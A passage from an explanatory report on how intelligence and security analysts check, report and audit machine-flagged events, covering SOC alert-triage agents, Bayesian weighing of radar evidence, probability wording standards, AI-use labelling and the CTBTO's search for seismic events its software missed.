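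Whether real people would follow such a display remains unknown. The researchers have designed a study in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would sort the same alerts under each display, but they have left it for future work. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has likewise proposed studying how analysts use the uncertainty estimates of large general-purpose models, because this is still unclear. One reason to test this is an experiment described by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, in which more than 225 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI tool that outperformed about three-quarters of them.

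### Fitting explanations to the reader

An engineer repairing a model needs a different explanation from an analyst deciding whether to believe it. This was a main finding of an earlier Turing Institute study from 2022, summarised in UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. The study recommended different kinds of explanation for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. It also found that technical explanations tended to concentrate on the mathematics, and recommended that analysts help prototype and test the models and their screens.

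Hughes and colleagues worked out how analysts might reduce the technical detail as they report upward. In their scheme, the analyst receives several technical measures, such as error rates, and reduces them to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency in past use. The analyst then combines these into a single rating of statistical confidence, which helps determine the standard probability terms used in the final assessment. Readers without technical training get the plain version, and anyone can ask for more detail.

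The proposal rests on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed outputs from an imaginary classifier. Only a minority of the officials asked for more technical detail. One participant in the research warned that describing a tool at length could lead decision-makers to give it more weight than other sources. These are informed opinions about what readers want, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

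Accuracy is a poor choice for one of the two remaining measures because it is misleading when targets are rare. An analyst would learn more from the precision of past flags of the same kind, for example "of the last 200 phones flagged for this reason, 3 belonged to couriers". Analysts can understand that sentence without statistical training, and it gives those new to the tool some of the experience that veterans already have.

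### Showing the label before or after the analyst's own judgement

If the analyst sees "courier, 0.9" before opening the records, the label may bias how they read them. Hughes and colleagues describe this risk as anchoring, where analysts keep giving too much weight to the machine's first insight even after human analysis contradicts it. The obvious remedy is to hide the label until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. The later discussion of over-reliance covers experiments on how often anchoring happens.

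This also gives the agency a record of the analyst's judgment made without seeing the machine's assessment, so it can later work out which was right when the two disagreed. The remedy is only partial, however, because the analyst still knows that any event in the queue has been flagged. To hide this as well, the agency would have to mix in unflagged events.

The other drawback is that recording a first judgement takes time. If it adds a minute to a six-minute check, the 20 analysts in the earlier example can review about 1,030 flagged events a day instead of 1,200. An agency might accept that reduction for events that could lead to a raid or an arrest, but not for routine ones.

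Alternatively, the system could advise the analyst only when its advice seems likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an interactive system that does this. In a large experiment, people using it made better decisions than people who received advice in a fixed way. Such a system has to predict when the analyst is about to make a mistake, which requires a history of that analyst's decisions with known outcomes. That history can be collected in breast screening, but it is often unavailable in signals intelligence.

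### "Look here" or "this is what it is"

A flag can point an analyst to an event without interpreting it, or it can come with an answer. Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD and three colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared the two approaches in chess, where a computer can judge the quality of every decision. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* gives their account of the experiment.

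About 300 players from 55 countries took part, 36 of them with official master titles. They played full games. In some, the software showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as critical without recommending a move. In the rest, the players had no help.

Recommended moves and attention signals were both better than no help. Recommended moves improved the immediate decision most, but once the help stopped, players made more mistakes in the moves that followed and took longer over them. The study calls this the "uncharted waters" effect. One participant admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals improved the immediate decision less, but they also improved play in the following moves.

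Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, but weaker players gained much less from the signals and often needed to be told the move.

The later mistakes may have a cause besides laziness, since a strong chess move can lead to a position that only a strong player knows how to handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. If the software can intervene only once, the best advice is the move with the best expected result given how this person will play afterwards, which may differ from the engine's own choice. In simulated games with few interventions, this advice did better than the engine's best move. The players were computer models of humans, so the result still needs testing on people.

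The chess experiment may not fully carry over to signals intelligence. Its software was almost always right, and the moments it marked were critical. If only one flag in 90 is real, analysts will take an instruction to look closely less seriously after a few dozen worthless flags, and nobody knows whether attention signals would still help. The damage to later decisions also depends on one decision leading to the next, as happens when an analyst follows a single network of phones for weeks but not when an analyst works through unrelated flags. Analysts also work with incomplete information, whereas a chess player sees the whole board.

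The findings on expertise and time probably transfer best. An experienced analyst with an hour to assess a phone doesn't need the software's verdict and may think better without it. But an operator whose aircraft has just detected a missile-guidance radar needs the name of the threat immediately. Poulidis and colleagues make the same exception for collision warnings to pilots.

### Letting software close events

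Software that only ranks events leaves the low-scoring ones in the queue, where somebody may still check them, but if it can close events, a low score becomes a final decision. Most events are worthless, so closing them automatically would save most of the analysts' time. Language-model agents are now meant to investigate each event before closing it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested this on 1,247 security alerts from four days of recorded network activity, 225 of which were related to an attack. An agent received one alert, could search the surrounding records, and then had to close the alert or escalate it to an analyst. The paper compared five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best design was also the simplest. It made at most three searches before deciding, and it closed 40.4% of the attack alerts instead of escalating them. The worst design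 closed 70.2%.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One agent, which chose each search based on the results of the last, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty and 30.3% when at least one returned records. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent looked in the wrong place, but the agents mostly acted as if nothing had happened. Asking an agent to review its own work led to more errors. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

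The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and the third decides. The third agent can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or if the search was complete enough to justify closing it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

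That is a large improvement. The drop in misses must come from how the first agent searches and what its instructions require, not from the challenge or the final ruling. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught exactly as many attacks as the full system. The third agent overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but each involved a harmless alert that the first agent had wanted to escalate.

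The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. In hindsight, escalating web-server errors and closing everything else would have worked slightly better than AIDA. Five attack alerts came from stages other than web scanning, including an intruder gaining extra privileges on a machine, and AIDA missed four of them. Five is too few for a firm conclusion, but an agency would worry most about missing unusual events like these. In a second recorded attack of a different type, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

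Real alert streams contain far fewer attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large site were linked to a true attack. If AIDA kept its error rates there, analysts would receive nearly all of the ten real alerts in every 100,000, along with about 1,170 false alarms. This would still spare them almost 99% of the work, and the model would cost around $11,000.

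GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the far more capable models of late 2026 may well do better. When the researchers ran AIDA on five openly available models, it caught between 9% and 100% of attacks, and one of the smallest models did as well as GPT-4.1. Because results vary this much, an agency would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model.

Researchers at George Mason University and the security company Fluency Security developed *CORTEX*, another system of cooperating agents. It reduced what they call the false-positive rate from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2%, but took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. Their definition of that rate is unclear, and read literally it counts alerts that the system wrongly dismissed. They give no separate figure for missed attacks. CORTEX also classifies alerts with "insufficient evidence" as needing no action,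 which is the same mistake as treating an empty search as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Closing a flagged event because a search found no supporting evidence is an easier mistake to make in signals intelligence than in corporate network security. A company's logs cover most of what happens on its network, but an agency collects only part of a target's communications and deletes much of what it collects. A search for a second call may find nothing because nobody intercepted the call. Software that closed events whenever a search found nothing would close the ones the agency knows least about.

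### Sending hard cases to senior analysts

Security centres already divide their staff into tiers, with junior analysts sorting alerts and senior analysts investigating the ones the juniors escalate. Software could do some of this routing if it could recognise a hard case. A score near 0.5 is a poor sign of one, because only 2% of events with that score in the live stream described above were real.

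Disagreement between models is more promising. In the test of the five agents, all five closed 879 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, but 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one agent. If analysts had received every alert that at least one agent escalated, they would have had 27% of the alerts to review and seen 88% of the attacks, compared with 60% of the attacks using the best single agent. This approach requires five investigations of every alert, and it would still have missed the 26 attacks that all five agents closed.

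Senior analysts have little time, so the material they receive with a hard case matters too. Given the chess results, they would probably do better with the evidence and the points in dispute than with a recommended verdict. A junior analyst with the same case may need the recommendation, along with a reminder of how often such recommendations are wrong.

### How a fluent summary hides evidence

A language model can turn all of this material into a paragraph that takes ten seconds to read. An earlier example was the summary "the caller is arranging a delivery for Thursday". On the recording, the caller might have said "maybe Thursday, if he brings it" over a bad line, and the transcription software might have guessed the word "Thursday". The summary leaves out every sign of doubt, although nothing in it is outright invented. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model's output may combine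 sources of varying reliability, and that one model's output may become another's input. An analyst therefore can't tell from the finished prose which parts are firm facts and which are guesses made two models earlier.

In one of AIDA's investigations, the first agent made a persuasive but mistaken argument. It reported, with a confidence of 0.95, that seven logins to one account in three minutes were too close together for a person and matched automated access. But the retrieved records showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the internal network, which is the pattern an ordinary mail program produces when it reconnects. The challenging agent caught the error because it worked from the records and was not given the first agent's reasoning.

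Designers can give analysts the same protection by putting the records beside the summary and linking each statement to the passage it came from. Hughes and colleagues consider accurate citations necessary for analysts to verify what a language model writes. AIDA also keeps a log that its agents can add to but not overwrite, with separate entries for searches that found records, searches that found none and searches that failed. An analyst could use the log to see what the software looked for but did not find, which a summary would normally leave out. AIDA's designers have not yet studied how analysts would use the log. Checking every link also takes time, and an analyst under pressure may read only the summary.

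## Checking a flagged event and reporting the result

After opening a flag and its supporting records, the analyst has to check whether the flag is correct and report the result. The American and British governments publish standards for intelligence reports, and leaked newsletters show how NSA coached its report writers. Outsiders have to use those standards, along with the rules of probability for weighing evidence, to infer how analysts check flags.

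In an invented example, a ship's receiver picks up a radar signal, and software flags it as coming from a rare type of air-defence radar that nobody has reported in the area. In the past, 5% of flags for this type were correct.

### Examining the signal

The analyst starts with the recorded pulses, if possible before reading the label. At this stage, the analyst is only checking that the receiver was working and that the pulses come from a single transmitter. Two ordinary radars operating at once can look like one unusual radar, because software that fails to separate them will measure the wrong interval between pulses. An analyst who finds the label plausible will be tempted to skip the recording. The two radars may then stay mislabeled for months, until somebody notices that the supposed rare radar appears whenever the same two ships are in port together.

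Next, the analyst measures the frequency, pulse length and interval again and compares them with the library of known radars. The signal may fit the rare type and three common types equally well. If analysts stop at the first match, the agency will record the rare radar as confirmed in places where only the common ones operate.

The strength of a check is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a result turns up when the flag is right than when it is wrong. The analyst uses it like this:

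new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the new measurements support the rare type for 80% of past flags that proved right and 10% of those that proved wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 8. A starting probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 19, or about 30%. Counting cases gives the same answer: among 1,000 such flags, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The check supports 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so only 40 of the 135 flags that pass are right. A flag that passes is still probably wrong, but an analyst who forgets the starting 5% may think it is 80% likely to be right because the check supports 80% of real cases.

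Both percentages have to come from past flags, not from radars in general. The software has already picked out signals that resemble the rare type, so a wrong flag will pass a similar test far more often than a random radar would. If the analyst only repeats the software's measurements, the ratio may be close to 1. Measuring something the software ignored, such as how the radar's beam sweeps, gives stronger evidence.

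### Looking for ways the flag could be wrong

Before looking for supporting evidence, the analyst lists what else could have produced the signal. The crew of a common radar may be using an unusual mode, or a navy may be testing equipment or transmitting a copy of the rare radar's pulses to mislead listeners. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets this step as a standard for all of them in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). Analysts should assess plausible alternatives, particularly when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. Without the list, no one can say which new facts should change the judgement. Ahmad Zaidan's case showed that someone must also test the innocent explanation, even when it is already on file.

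Each explanation gives the analyst something to look for. An air-defence battery with the rare radar would also use radios. Suppose a listening station would report such radio traffic 80% of the time if the battery was there and 8% of the time if it was not. If the station reports nothing, the probability that the battery is there falls from 30% to about 9%. But if hills blocked most of the signal, the station might report traffic only 10% of the time with the battery there and 1% without it. Silence would then lower the probability only to 28%.

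An analyst can easily record that a search found nothing without recording how likely it was to find anything. A later analyst may then treat the empty search as evidence that nothing was there. The AI agents described earlier closed so many real security alerts because they made this mistake.

### Corroboration and echoes

Now suppose the station does report the radio traffic. This report is ten times as likely if the battery is there as if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds rise from 8:19 to 80:19, and the probability rises from 30% to about 81%.

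This holds only if the station did not get its information from the ship. If the station's report just repeats the ship's intercept, it would have appeared whether the flag was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays near 30%.

Even a little doubt about whether the station is independent makes its report much weaker evidence. If there is a one in ten chance that the station only passes on what the ship sends, its report raises the probability to 67% instead of 81%. If the chance is one in two, the report raises it to only 41%. The effect is this large because a repeated report always agrees with the original, even when the original is wrong, whereas an independent station seldom reports traffic that isn't there. The analyst therefore has to trace each supporting report back to its sensor. Otherwise, several findings that seem separate will all lose support if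 the original intercept turns out to be faulty.

Two sources can also be independent in one respect but not in another. A second receiver would expose a fault in the first, but if both rely on the same library of known radar signals, a wrong entry will make both misidentify the signal. A satellite photograph could reveal that error, though the launcher it shows might be a dummy. An opponent who transmits a copy of a radar's pulses will cause a false detection on every receiver in range.

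A false corroboration of this sort preceded the American escalation in Vietnam. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, and two days later American ships reported a second attack. The commander on the scene had doubts. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, officials in Washington dismissed those doubts because of an intercepted North Vietnamese message that claimed to have shot down two American planes. A later review found that the message was a fuller report on the fighting of 2 August. To catch the error, an analyst had to ask when the events in the message took place, not only when it was sent.

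In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, NSA historian Robert Hanyok explains that the supposed second attack was the main reason Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave President Johnson a free hand in Southeast Asia. Hanyok concluded that the attack never happened and that officials did not receive the complete intelligence. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack. Giles disputed other statements, and Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

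Agencies' reporting practices can make one event look like several. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2005), a column in the newsletter of NSA's Signals Intelligence Directorate, criticized reporters who wrote a separate report for every intercept, even when several concerned the same event. They did so partly because high report counts impressed managers. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2006) told reporters not to cite other agencies' reports, or even to mention "a CIA report", because doing so would reveal a source. As a result, a reader with reports from two agencies may be unable to tell that one is based on the other.

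### Deciding, and recording why

The analyst can confirm the flag, correct it, reject it, or hold it until the agency has collected more. No single probability threshold separates these decisions. If there is a 30% chance that the signal came from the rare radar, it would be wrong to record the radar as confirmed, but a commander might still send aircraft around the site because a detour does far less harm than a missile hit.

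Correction is the easiest of the four to neglect. If the signal turns out not to be the rare type named in the label, the analyst may reject it and move on, even though it could be a type missing from the library. The agency may find years later that its analysts dismissed a new radar a dozen times because it was not the labeled type.

Holding suits an event like the one in the example at 30%. SIDtoday advised reporters to hold a non-urgent item while they searched for corroboration. A held event needs a review date and a note of what evidence is missing, because without them it is in effect rejected without anyone having decided to reject it.

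The record should let another analyst repeat the judgement. It should include the software's version and score, the checks the analyst made, the explanations they ruled out and the source of each supporting report. British standards also require assessments to be "auditable", with full references (Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment [PHIA], 2025). An analyst under time pressure may record only "confirmed", and the next person then can't tell whether the analyst examined the pulses or just agreed with the label.

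Software can make the record easier to keep. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes CISpaces, a research prototype in which analysts set out competing hypotheses, link them to evidence and record provenance. The researchers tested it with professional intelligence analysts and found signs that they would adopt it for daily work. Its main drawback was that it did not fit the formats the analysts' organisations use for incoming and outgoing material.

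### Checking a conversation

Analysts check a radar mostly by measuring its signal. With an intercepted phone call, a person or a machine may transcribe the words wrongly, the translation may be poor, and a reader may misunderstand an accurate translation. If each stage goes right nine times in ten and the errors are unrelated, all three go right only 73% of the time. Each stage also needs its own check, because a second listener can settle a disputed word, but only someone who knows the speakers can say what they meant by it.

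After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, the State Department released a translation of the pilot's radio messages and later revised it. According to CBS News, "I have enough time" became "They do not see me". The two phrases differ so much that the first listeners probably misheard the Russian.

Even a perfect transcript might not have shown what the Soviets believed they were shooting at. American intelligence officials had quickly concluded that the Soviets did not realise the plane was a civilian airliner, according to documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. President Reagan nevertheless spoke of "definite proof" that they had intentionally destroyed a civilian airliner. HistoryNet recounts how errors of translation and analysis also helped persuade officials that there had been an attack in the Gulf of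 Tonkin.

Likelihood ratios are harder to estimate for conversations than for radar signals. An agency can test a radar check on hundreds of recordings of known radars and count the results, but it seldom has hundreds of similar calls whose meaning it later confirmed, so an analyst who assigns a ratio of 8 to a turn of phrase is guessing. It still helps to ask whether an innocent caller would have said the same thing. Someone expecting flour is as likely to mention "Thursday" as someone expecting explosives, so the word has a ratio close to 1, even if it sounds ominous in a summary.

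A speaker may also be lying or know that someone is listening. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2006) told reporters they must warn readers when they had information that a speaker was spreading disinformation.

### Words for probability and confidence

NSA's reporters once used "possible" for a likelihood of about 20% and "probable" for about 80%. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2005) reports that the agency's 1985 style manual graded statements from A to D, apparently copying a scale that linguists used for transcripts and translations. NSA's Reporting Board called this "comparing apples and oranges", because working out what someone said and working out what they meant are different skills. By 2005 it had abandoned fixed percentages and told reporters to choose words they could defend.

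ODNI now prescribes two sets of terms for American analysts and discourages mixing them. British analysts use the scale in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American terms | Range | British terms | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | up to 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
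| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely, probable | 55–75% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% and above |

At 81%, an American analyst would call the radar finding "very likely" and a British analyst would call it "highly likely". The probability was 41% when there was an even chance that the second source was a repeat. At that level, the American would write "unlikely" and the British analyst "realistic possibility", which readers could easily take for opposite judgements.

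Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for the judgement is. The 81% depends heavily on the starting figure of 5%, which may come from only a few dozen past flags. With the same evidence, a starting figure of 3% gives 71% and one of 10% gives 90%. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex or changeable the situation is. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since "high confidence that an attack is likely" leaves readers unsure how likely the attack is.

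A report on the invented radar might therefore read: "The signal very likely came from the rare air-defence radar. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because it relies on one recording and one radio intercept. A photograph of the site showing no launchers would lower our estimate." The last sentence follows another ODNI standard, under which analysts should name developments that would change their judgement.

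These rules partly grew out of the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. A research note from the National Intelligence University in the United States lists it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty.

### Marking what the machine contributed

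NSA's 2006 guidance divided a report's content into "SIGINT facts" (what the intercept contained), "collateral" (published or broadcast information from outside signals intelligence) and "comments" (the reporter's interpretation). Reporters had to label collateral and comments clearly, partly so that law enforcement officers would use only the SIGINT facts, and only as leads. NSA's Reporting Board found that some reports contained no intercepted material.

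A machine-written summary of a call doesn't belong to any of these kinds, because it is neither the caller's words nor a reporter's interpretation. If a report presents it as a SIGINT fact, readers will mistake the model's guess for what the caller said. Some Israeli intelligence reports on Gaza reportedly lost this distinction, with serious consequences that a later section describes.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for American intelligence agencies, requires them to notify recipients of intelligence data when AI produced or substantially influenced it, for instance through a watermark. Agencies can omit the notice to protect operations, security or sources. They must keep data traceable through AI systems as far as practicable, and staff must be able to reject or replace AI findings. The analyst remains responsible for the conclusion. Federal News Network reported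 on a separate standard from December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, in analysts' work.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, already uses such a label. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, told a conference that the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) now surround every product that no human hands have touched, according to Breaking Defense. Executive Gov reported him saying that NGA was the first American intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. One label is enough for a fully automatic product, but a signals report may combine a machine transcript, a machine translation and a linguist's correction of one word, so its readers would need a mark on each part.

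The American rules may soon change. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was drafting a new policy framework and standards. In June a presidential memorandum rescinded the earlier memorandum on which much of the AI directive's risk management rests. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new memorandum also ordered agencies to update their AI policies. The existing AI directive was still on ODNI's official list in July. Its labelling rule does not depend on the rescinded memorandum, but the update could still change or remove that rule.

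### How officials receive AI-assisted intelligence

In a 2024 Alan Turing Institute study, Hughes and colleagues examined what happens when such reports reach senior officials. They gave 16 of these officials a fictional election-security crisis that included intelligence from an imaginary classifier.

The officials examined the AI-based findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. All were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. They considered the classifier's output a good reason to investigate further but not enough for high-stakes action. An analyst should treat the radar flag at 30% in much the same way.

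Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it. One of those others admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide. The researchers responded with six recommendations: standard wording for AI-related uncertainty, reports with technical detail available on request, a review of analysts' training needs, training for decision-makers, optional expert briefings before major decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems. They also concluded that analysts need not mention every minor use of AI, and that in most cases stating that AI had played a part would be enough.

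The exercise was small, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual. The study also excluded tactical decisions, where a commander with ten minutes to decide may act without corroboration that an official with more time might demand. Hughes and colleagues point out that analysts are short of time too, and that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saved.

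The recommendations have had little visible effect. The researchers wanted PHIA to write the guidance on AI-related uncertainty, but PHIA's March 2025 public guidance on uncertainty does not mention AI. An analyst can use its confidence ratings for a finding that relies on a model, but has no standard phrase for saying that the model is the weakest part of the evidence. The agencies may have adopted more in classified guidance. In the United States, the 2025 directive introduced the notice of AI use and a central register of models, though nothing indicates that the British study prompted either.

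### When verdicts become training data

An analyst's verdict may also become a training example for the software, labelling that kind of signal as of interest if the event was confirmed and not of interest if it was rejected. Whitworth described the same process for satellite images in an interview on Audioboom, and said that training the machine correctly required "the best in the business".

Because real events are so rare, even good analysts can produce bad labels. Suppose they examine 1,000 flags for the rare radar, of which 50 are right. They recognise 90% of the right flags and mistakenly accept 5% of the wrong ones, the same rates as in the cyber defence simulation described earlier. They will confirm 45 real cases and about 48 false ones. More than half of the "confirmed" examples are then wrong, and a model trained on them will learn to flag the harmless signals that fool analysts.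 The agency will also overestimate its software's accuracy, recording about 9% of flags as right when only 5% are.

The harm from wrong rejections is harder to see. Suppose the rare radar acquires a new mode and analysts, who have never seen it, reject the first few examples. After retraining on those labels, the model gives such signals lower scores. Once the scores drop below the threshold, analysts no longer see the signals and can't correct the labels. Hughes and colleagues describe how bias can also grow through collection. A biased model influences which data an agency gathers next, then makes predictions about those data with even more confidence.

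An agency can limit the damage by recording what each verdict was based on. Events on hold should stay out of the training data, because treating them as rejections would train the model to treat unresolved events as harmless. A verdict that an analyst reached before seeing the software's label is a better training example than one the label may have influenced. Verdicts with independent corroboration are better still, but training only on those would create a new bias towards places where the agency has a second sensor.

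## Looking for events the machine missed

Analysts can't measure the miss rate by checking only flagged events, and doing so makes the software look better than it is. In the first invented example, the agency's records would list 16 real events, all found by the software, for an apparent miss rate of zero. If a tip from another agency later revealed one of the four missed events, the apparent rate would rise to one in 17, or about 6%, when the true rate was 20%.

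An agency that keeps only verdicts on flags can see precision improve while the software misses more events. In the example of 10,000 signals, raising the threshold from its lowest setting to its highest increased precision from 5% to 25%, but also increased misses from 9 to 84. The agency's records would not include the 75 extra misses.

Analysts can find out what the software misses only by searching the material it did not flag. The International Data Centre in Vienna, which looks for nuclear explosions, is the best-documented organisation that does this every day.

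### How the data centre builds its bulletin

The centre belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Its preparatory commission runs a worldwide monitoring network, although the 1996 treaty has not entered into force. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations were installed and certified by the end of 2025. Most record seismic waves, underwater sound or infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. The others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

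Software first processes each station's recording separately. It compares the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and notes an "arrival" when the ratio passes a threshold. It then searches for places and times that could explain a group of arrivals at different stations, and lists each one as an event. Three versions of the list appear as more data come in, about one and a half, four and six hours after the signals.

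*Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, by Graham and Le Bras, describes how analysts work from the third version. They reject false events and correct the others, then scan for events the software missed. Reviewers check the result, and a final quality check precedes the Reviewed Event Bulletin. An event qualifies for that bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded it and the measurements carry enough weight. Confirmed events that don't meet both conditions stay in a longer list, the Late Event Bulletin. From 2000 to 2020, the reviewed bulletin listed 666,465 events and the longer one 818,394.

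### What analysts reject and add

In *Preliminary Analysis of the International Data Centre Pipeline*, written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Gauthier (2009) examined 26 days of data from October 2002. The software listed 3,758 events. Analysts rejected 2,052 (55%), kept 1,706 and added 240 that the software had missed, so additions made up 12% of the bulletin. Some of the rejected events may have been real but too poorly recorded to qualify for the bulletin.

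Graham and Le Bras estimated that, over the twenty years to 2020, analysts rejected about 50% of the events on the automatic list, and that the events they added made up about 17% of the reviewed bulletin. In 2025 Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, also found that scanning supplied about 17% of the bulletin. The great majority of these events were below magnitude 4.

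Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives a lower figure, with only about 60% of bulletin events starting from the automatic list. Part of the gap may come from how researchers count. In Gauthier's data, analysts built 71 of the 240 additions partly from arrivals that the software had assigned to false events, and researchers could count these as either corrections or misses.

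Ali and Alamneh describe three ways analysts scan for missed events. One tool displays when waves from a possible event should reach each station, so analysts can look for faint signals at those times. A machine-learning program called NET-VISA suggests events that may be missing from the automatic list. Analysts also read the raw recordings by eye, especially after a large earthquake, when aftershocks come close together.

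The added events also help engineers work out why the software missed them. Gauthier found that their signals were typically at least as clear as those of the events the software had found, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped much. Many misses happened because two events occurred close together and the software mixed up their arrivals. Missed events also differed from the others in their timing and direction errors, so Gauthier recommended calibrating the stations better. Ali and Alamneh sort misses by place, size, depth and station for the same purpose, and use the results to decide which stations most need maintenance. A signals intelligence agency could sort its misses in a similar way. If most missed calls were in one dialect, the fault would probably lie in the transcription software, and lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

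### NET-VISA

NET-VISA uses the same arrivals as the older software but groups them differently. Its statistical model includes how often events occur in each region, how long waves take to reach each station, and how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size. The program proposes an event, tries assigning arrivals to it, and shifts its place and time to improve the fit. It drops the event if noise explains the arrivals better. An event also becomes less likely if a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing. The model allows some chance of an event everywhere on Earth, since a country could test a bomb where no earthquake has ever occurred.

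Analysts have used NET-VISA for scanning since January 2018. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared the following 1,200 days with two earlier periods of the same length. The Late Event Bulletin gained about 4.6% more events, or seven a day, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9%. The gain probably came from the software rather than from more earthquakes, because the automatic list shrank slightly in the later period, which Ali and colleagues attribute to fewer earthquakes. Many of the extra events may have been minor, because Graham and Le Bras noticed that after January 2018 additions made up a larger share of the Late Event Bulletin than of the reviewed bulletin.

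CTBTO reports that the commission's technical working group approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' new starting point in 2025. The approved version learns from a long run of past data. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues had compared a version trained on about ten years of data with one that relearned every week. The ten-year version found 78% of the events in the Late Event Bulletin, and the weekly version found 77%. Their combined error score counted a miss about ten times as heavily as a false alarm, a choice of k like those discussed earlier. But they used the analysts' own bulletin as the answer key, so any real event that NET-VISA found and the analysts had missed was counted as a false alarm.

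Analysts could also lose a second opinion if they start from NET-VISA's list. NET-VISA exposed the older program's failures because it was a different program, so once it produces the main list, analysts will need another way to find the events it misses. Neither program can use a signal that the station detector failed to pick up, so using both would not remove that weakness.

### Events that the analysts missed too

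Staff at the data centre went back to the raw recordings to look for such signals. Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), in *International Data Centre*, studied the aftershocks of a very large earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012. They chose 16 aftershocks, cut a few seconds from the recordings of each as templates, and moved the templates step by step along 44 days of recordings from seven stations. At each step a computer calculated the correlation:

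CC = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x stands for the readings in the template and y for those in the recording. Two identical shapes give a correlation of 1, and unrelated noise gives nearly 0. Each station had many sensors, and averaging over them made even a correlation of about 0.2 stand out. The ordinary detector measures only a signal's strength, so it can miss a faint signal whose shape matches the template.

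The search produced 2,763 candidates that were not in the bulletin, more than the analysts had time to review. They examined a random 250 and confirmed 70, or 28%. At that rate, the candidates would include about 750 missed events, or between roughly 600 and 900 allowing for sampling error. The bulletin listed 1,181 events, so software and analysts together had missed almost 40% of the aftershocks that met the centre's own criteria. Any aftershocks that resembled none of the 16 templates would add to the number missed.

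Bobrov and colleagues had analysts check all the most serious candidates, those recorded by six or seven of the seven stations. The analysts found 16 new events, including one of magnitude 4.95 about 13 minutes after the main earthquake.

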